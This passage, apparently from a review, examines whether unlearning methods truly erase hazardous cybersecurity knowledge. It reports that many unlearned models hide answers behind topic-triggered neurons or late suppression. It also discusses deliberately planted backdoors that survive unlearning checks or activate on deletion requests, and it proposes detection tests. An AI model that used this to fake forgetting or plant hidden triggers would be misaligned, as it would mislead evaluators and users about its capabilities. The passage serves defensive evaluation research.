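Here $\eta$ is the variance of the disturbance from the word and $\nu$ is the variance of the added noise. The ratio $r$ compares how sensitive the loss is to the activations with and without the word. If $\eta = \nu$ and $r = 1$, $p$ is about 35 per cent. Quadrupling the noise variance raises $p$ to 42 per cent, but no amount of noise can raise it above 50 per cent, so the guarantee is weak.

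The theorem also assumes that the finished model's activations contain the noise, although RNA adds it only during training. If RMU's retain loss is calculated at the layer that receives the noise, the noise cancels out on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_\theta - z_0 - \delta\|^2 = \|z_\theta - z_0\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so the average objective is the same as without RNA. Any benefit in that case must come from the randomness of individual training steps, which the theorem does not describe.

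RNA blurs the boundary between text that triggers the reaction and text that does not. It does not remove the forgotten knowledge, as Dang and colleagues acknowledge. The altered questions also do not show that the knowledge is still there, because a model could lose the facts and still react badly to the topic.

### Picking a letter and ranking the answer texts

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for the knowledge itself in 23 public models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP-cyber, the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. They did the work in the Anthropic Fellows programme and published it in November 2026.

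The standard score depends only on which letter the model prefers. The alternative is to remove the letters and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the answer texts. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to get lower values. Evaluators often correct for this by averaging the logarithms:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k} \log P(t_j \mid \text{question},\, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

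where answer $k$ consists of the tokens $t_1$ to $t_{n_k}$. The model's preferred answer is the one with the highest $s_k$.

Suppose the question is which network port web servers normally use for encrypted traffic. The correct answer is 443. An unlearned model might give these probabilities:

| Answer | Letter | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 443 | A | 0.24 | 0.31 |
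| 80 | B | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 22 | C | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 25 | D | 0.24 | 0.02 |

On the standard test, the model wrongly picks B. But it still assigns the text "443" by far the highest probability, so unlearning has disturbed its choice of letter more than its knowledge of the answer.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct text first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. Their scores on the standard test had dropped towards chance, while their general performance had held up.

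This is good evidence that scoring models on the answer letter they choose overstates forgetting. The count is crude, though, because a model that ranks the correct text first on 51 per cent of the questions counts the same as one that does so on 95 per cent. Some correct answers may also be easy to guess from their wording, so the results should be compared with those of a model trained on filtered data.

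### Two ways of hiding an answer

Shone and Dunlap then compared the neurons of the unlearned models with those of the originals. In these models, each neuron adds a fixed vector to a running total that passes from layer to layer:

$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i$$

where $w_i$ is neuron $i$'s vector and $a_i(x)$, its activation, sets how much of that vector it adds for text $x$. A neuron "fires" strongly when its activation is large.

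After unlearning with the methods that had the best standard scores, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before, but still fired weakly on other text. If the running total has a length of 20 and a neuron normally adds a vector of length 0.2, firing 100 times more strongly makes its contribution as large as the total. According to Infobae, the resulting noise disrupts the model's calculation of the answer but does not remove the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap compare the mechanism to a backdoor, with cybersecurity text as the trigger.

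With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to withstand later retraining), the model instead seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. A Chinese press report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), adds that these methods amplified neurons already active on all kinds of text, by 3 to 50 times, or by hundreds of times with TAR. The damage therefore spread to text unrelated to cybersecurity.

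This makes Dang and colleagues' general claim less convincing. They describe both families of methods as backdoor-like, but the suppression in NPO and SimNPO was much less specific to the topic. The broader damage these methods do to the model might also explain some of the larger losses on the altered MMLU questions.

Changes to the models' internals provide stronger evidence that the answers had survived. One tested model had about 460,000 neurons. In some of the unlearned models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state brought back lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The restored neurons are unlikely to have carried the knowledge back into the model themselves. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get even one fact wrong,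 so a few dozen probably don't hold the answers to many different questions.

A second experiment avoids most of this objection. In models unlearned with K-FADE and CUT, two other methods, cybersecurity questions shifted the internal activations in one common direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed that direction, the share of questions for which the correct text ranked first rose from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent, according to 新智元. Because they removed the same direction for every question, the removal can't have supplied each question's correct answer.

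The starting figures are below half. If they cover the same questions as the main test, these models were not among the 14 that still ranked the correct answer text first on most questions, yet they retained much of the knowledge. Comparing answer texts can therefore also miss suppressed knowledge, and the nine remaining models may still retain it.

### Why the best scores may come from a trigger

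The benchmark's design may favour methods that make the model react to the topic. A method for WMDP-cyber trains the model on a collection of texts, but the evaluator tests the model with questions about facts that may not appear in those texts. Removing only the facts in the texts might therefore lower the score very little. A method can lower it much more by making the model fail on anything that looks like cybersecurity.

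According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap suspect that a technique that truly erased dangerous information might not do well on current tests, because that information is connected to other subjects in the model. They also doubt that a trained model can completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that was missing from the forget set. They suggest instead keeping dangerous knowledge separate from the start of training, as the GRAM method aims to do.

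As Inc. Russia points out, the study does not prove that complete removal is impossible. It used a single benchmark and public research models, not Anthropic's commercial ones. It did not test whether any of the 14 models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Ranking a correct answer above three wrong ones is much easier than writing it unprompted, and an attack requires more than isolated facts.

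### Triggers that someone plants on purpose

The reactions described so far are accidents of training. But *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone can deliberately make a language model that passes standard unlearning checks yet recalls the forgotten knowledge when a hidden trigger appears. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) showed that an image classifier can contain a backdoor that a deletion request switches on.

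The first risk matters most when people download an unlearned model from a developer they don't know. The second affects any service that trains on data from the public and accepts deletion requests. In either case, good forget and retain scores are weak evidence that the model is safe to use.

### Checks for a learned reaction

To test for an accidental trigger, the evaluator can add words from the forgotten topic to harmless questions and see whether accuracy falls. An odd word can confuse any model, so the same questions also need a version with an unrelated control word, and the original model should answer both versions. If $A_u$ is the unlearned model's accuracy and $A_o$ the original's, the effect of the trigger is

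$$[A_u(\text{control}) - A_u(\text{topic})] - [A_o(\text{control}) - A_o(\text{topic})]$$

Suppose the unlearned model scores 56 per cent with the control word and 44 with the topic word, while the original scores 58 and 57. Accuracy falls by 12 percentage points in the unlearned model and 1 in the original, so the effect is 11 points. A fall in accuracy is more useful here than an attack success rate, because the output may be anything from a wrong letter to gibberish.

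Evaluators should put possible trigger words in several places, such as the question, a wrong option and a passing remark, and include some questions that need a written answer. After a deletion request, the obvious word to test is the person's name. If the model produces gibberish whenever that name appears in a prompt, it will also do so for other people with the same name, and the gibberish will be a sign that somebody may have asked for a deletion.

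An evaluator with access to the weights can also compare activations on forget text and retain text. For each neuron $i$ and each body of text $S$, a simple measure is

$$\rho_i(S) = \frac{\text{average } |a_i| \text{ on } S \text{ in the unlearned model}}{\text{average } |a_i| \text{ on } S \text{ in the original model}}$$

If a few neurons have a ratio of 50 on forget text and about 1 on retain text, the model has probably learned to react to the topic. High ratios on both kinds of text suggest broader suppression. Unlike a linear probe, this comparison needs no training. The evaluator should use new text on the topic, including harmless passages such as advice on choosing a password, to see how far the reaction spreads.

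A high ratio doesn't show that the knowledge is still there. To test for it, the evaluator can restore the affected neurons, check whether the correct answer texts return to first place, and repeat the test with randomly chosen neurons. Low ratios don't rule out a reaction, because the change may be spread thinly over many neurons.

Comparing activations may also help when a developer hasn't disclosed what a model was trained to forget. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a language model's activations, which simple tools can use to identify the subject. This finding concerns narrow fine-tuning in general, so it still needs testing on unlearned models.

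Because someone may plant a trigger deliberately, the developer should also record who supplied the forget set and the retain set, who ran the unlearning, and which version of the original model they started from. The record should cover the sources of the original training data too, since a deletion request that looks ordinary can still activate a backdoor. With these details, an independent evaluator can repeat the run and compare the two models. Reusing the same data would reproduce any problem in it, so the evaluator should replace data from doubtful sources where possible.

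### When nobody knows the trigger

These tests work best when the trigger is the forgotten topic itself, because the evaluator knows which words to try. A planted trigger could be any phrase, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences, so trying phrases at random is impractical. Activations on forget and retain text may also look normal if neither contains the trigger.

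In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 language models by pushing their activations in a chosen direction. A direction based on six general questions, which Anthropic had earlier used to detect hidden behaviour, worked no better than random directions. A direction based on the trigger did better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. The experiment only tested disabling backdoors, so the six questions might still help to detect them.

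Comparing the weights is more promising, because a planted trigger has to change some of them whether or not the evaluator finds the phrase. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with its original version, and used the differences to build auditing methods that find hidden behaviour from the weights. Their test models included some with planted backdoors. In an unlearned model, however, the evaluator would also have to separate a backdoor's changes from the many intended changes made by unlearning.
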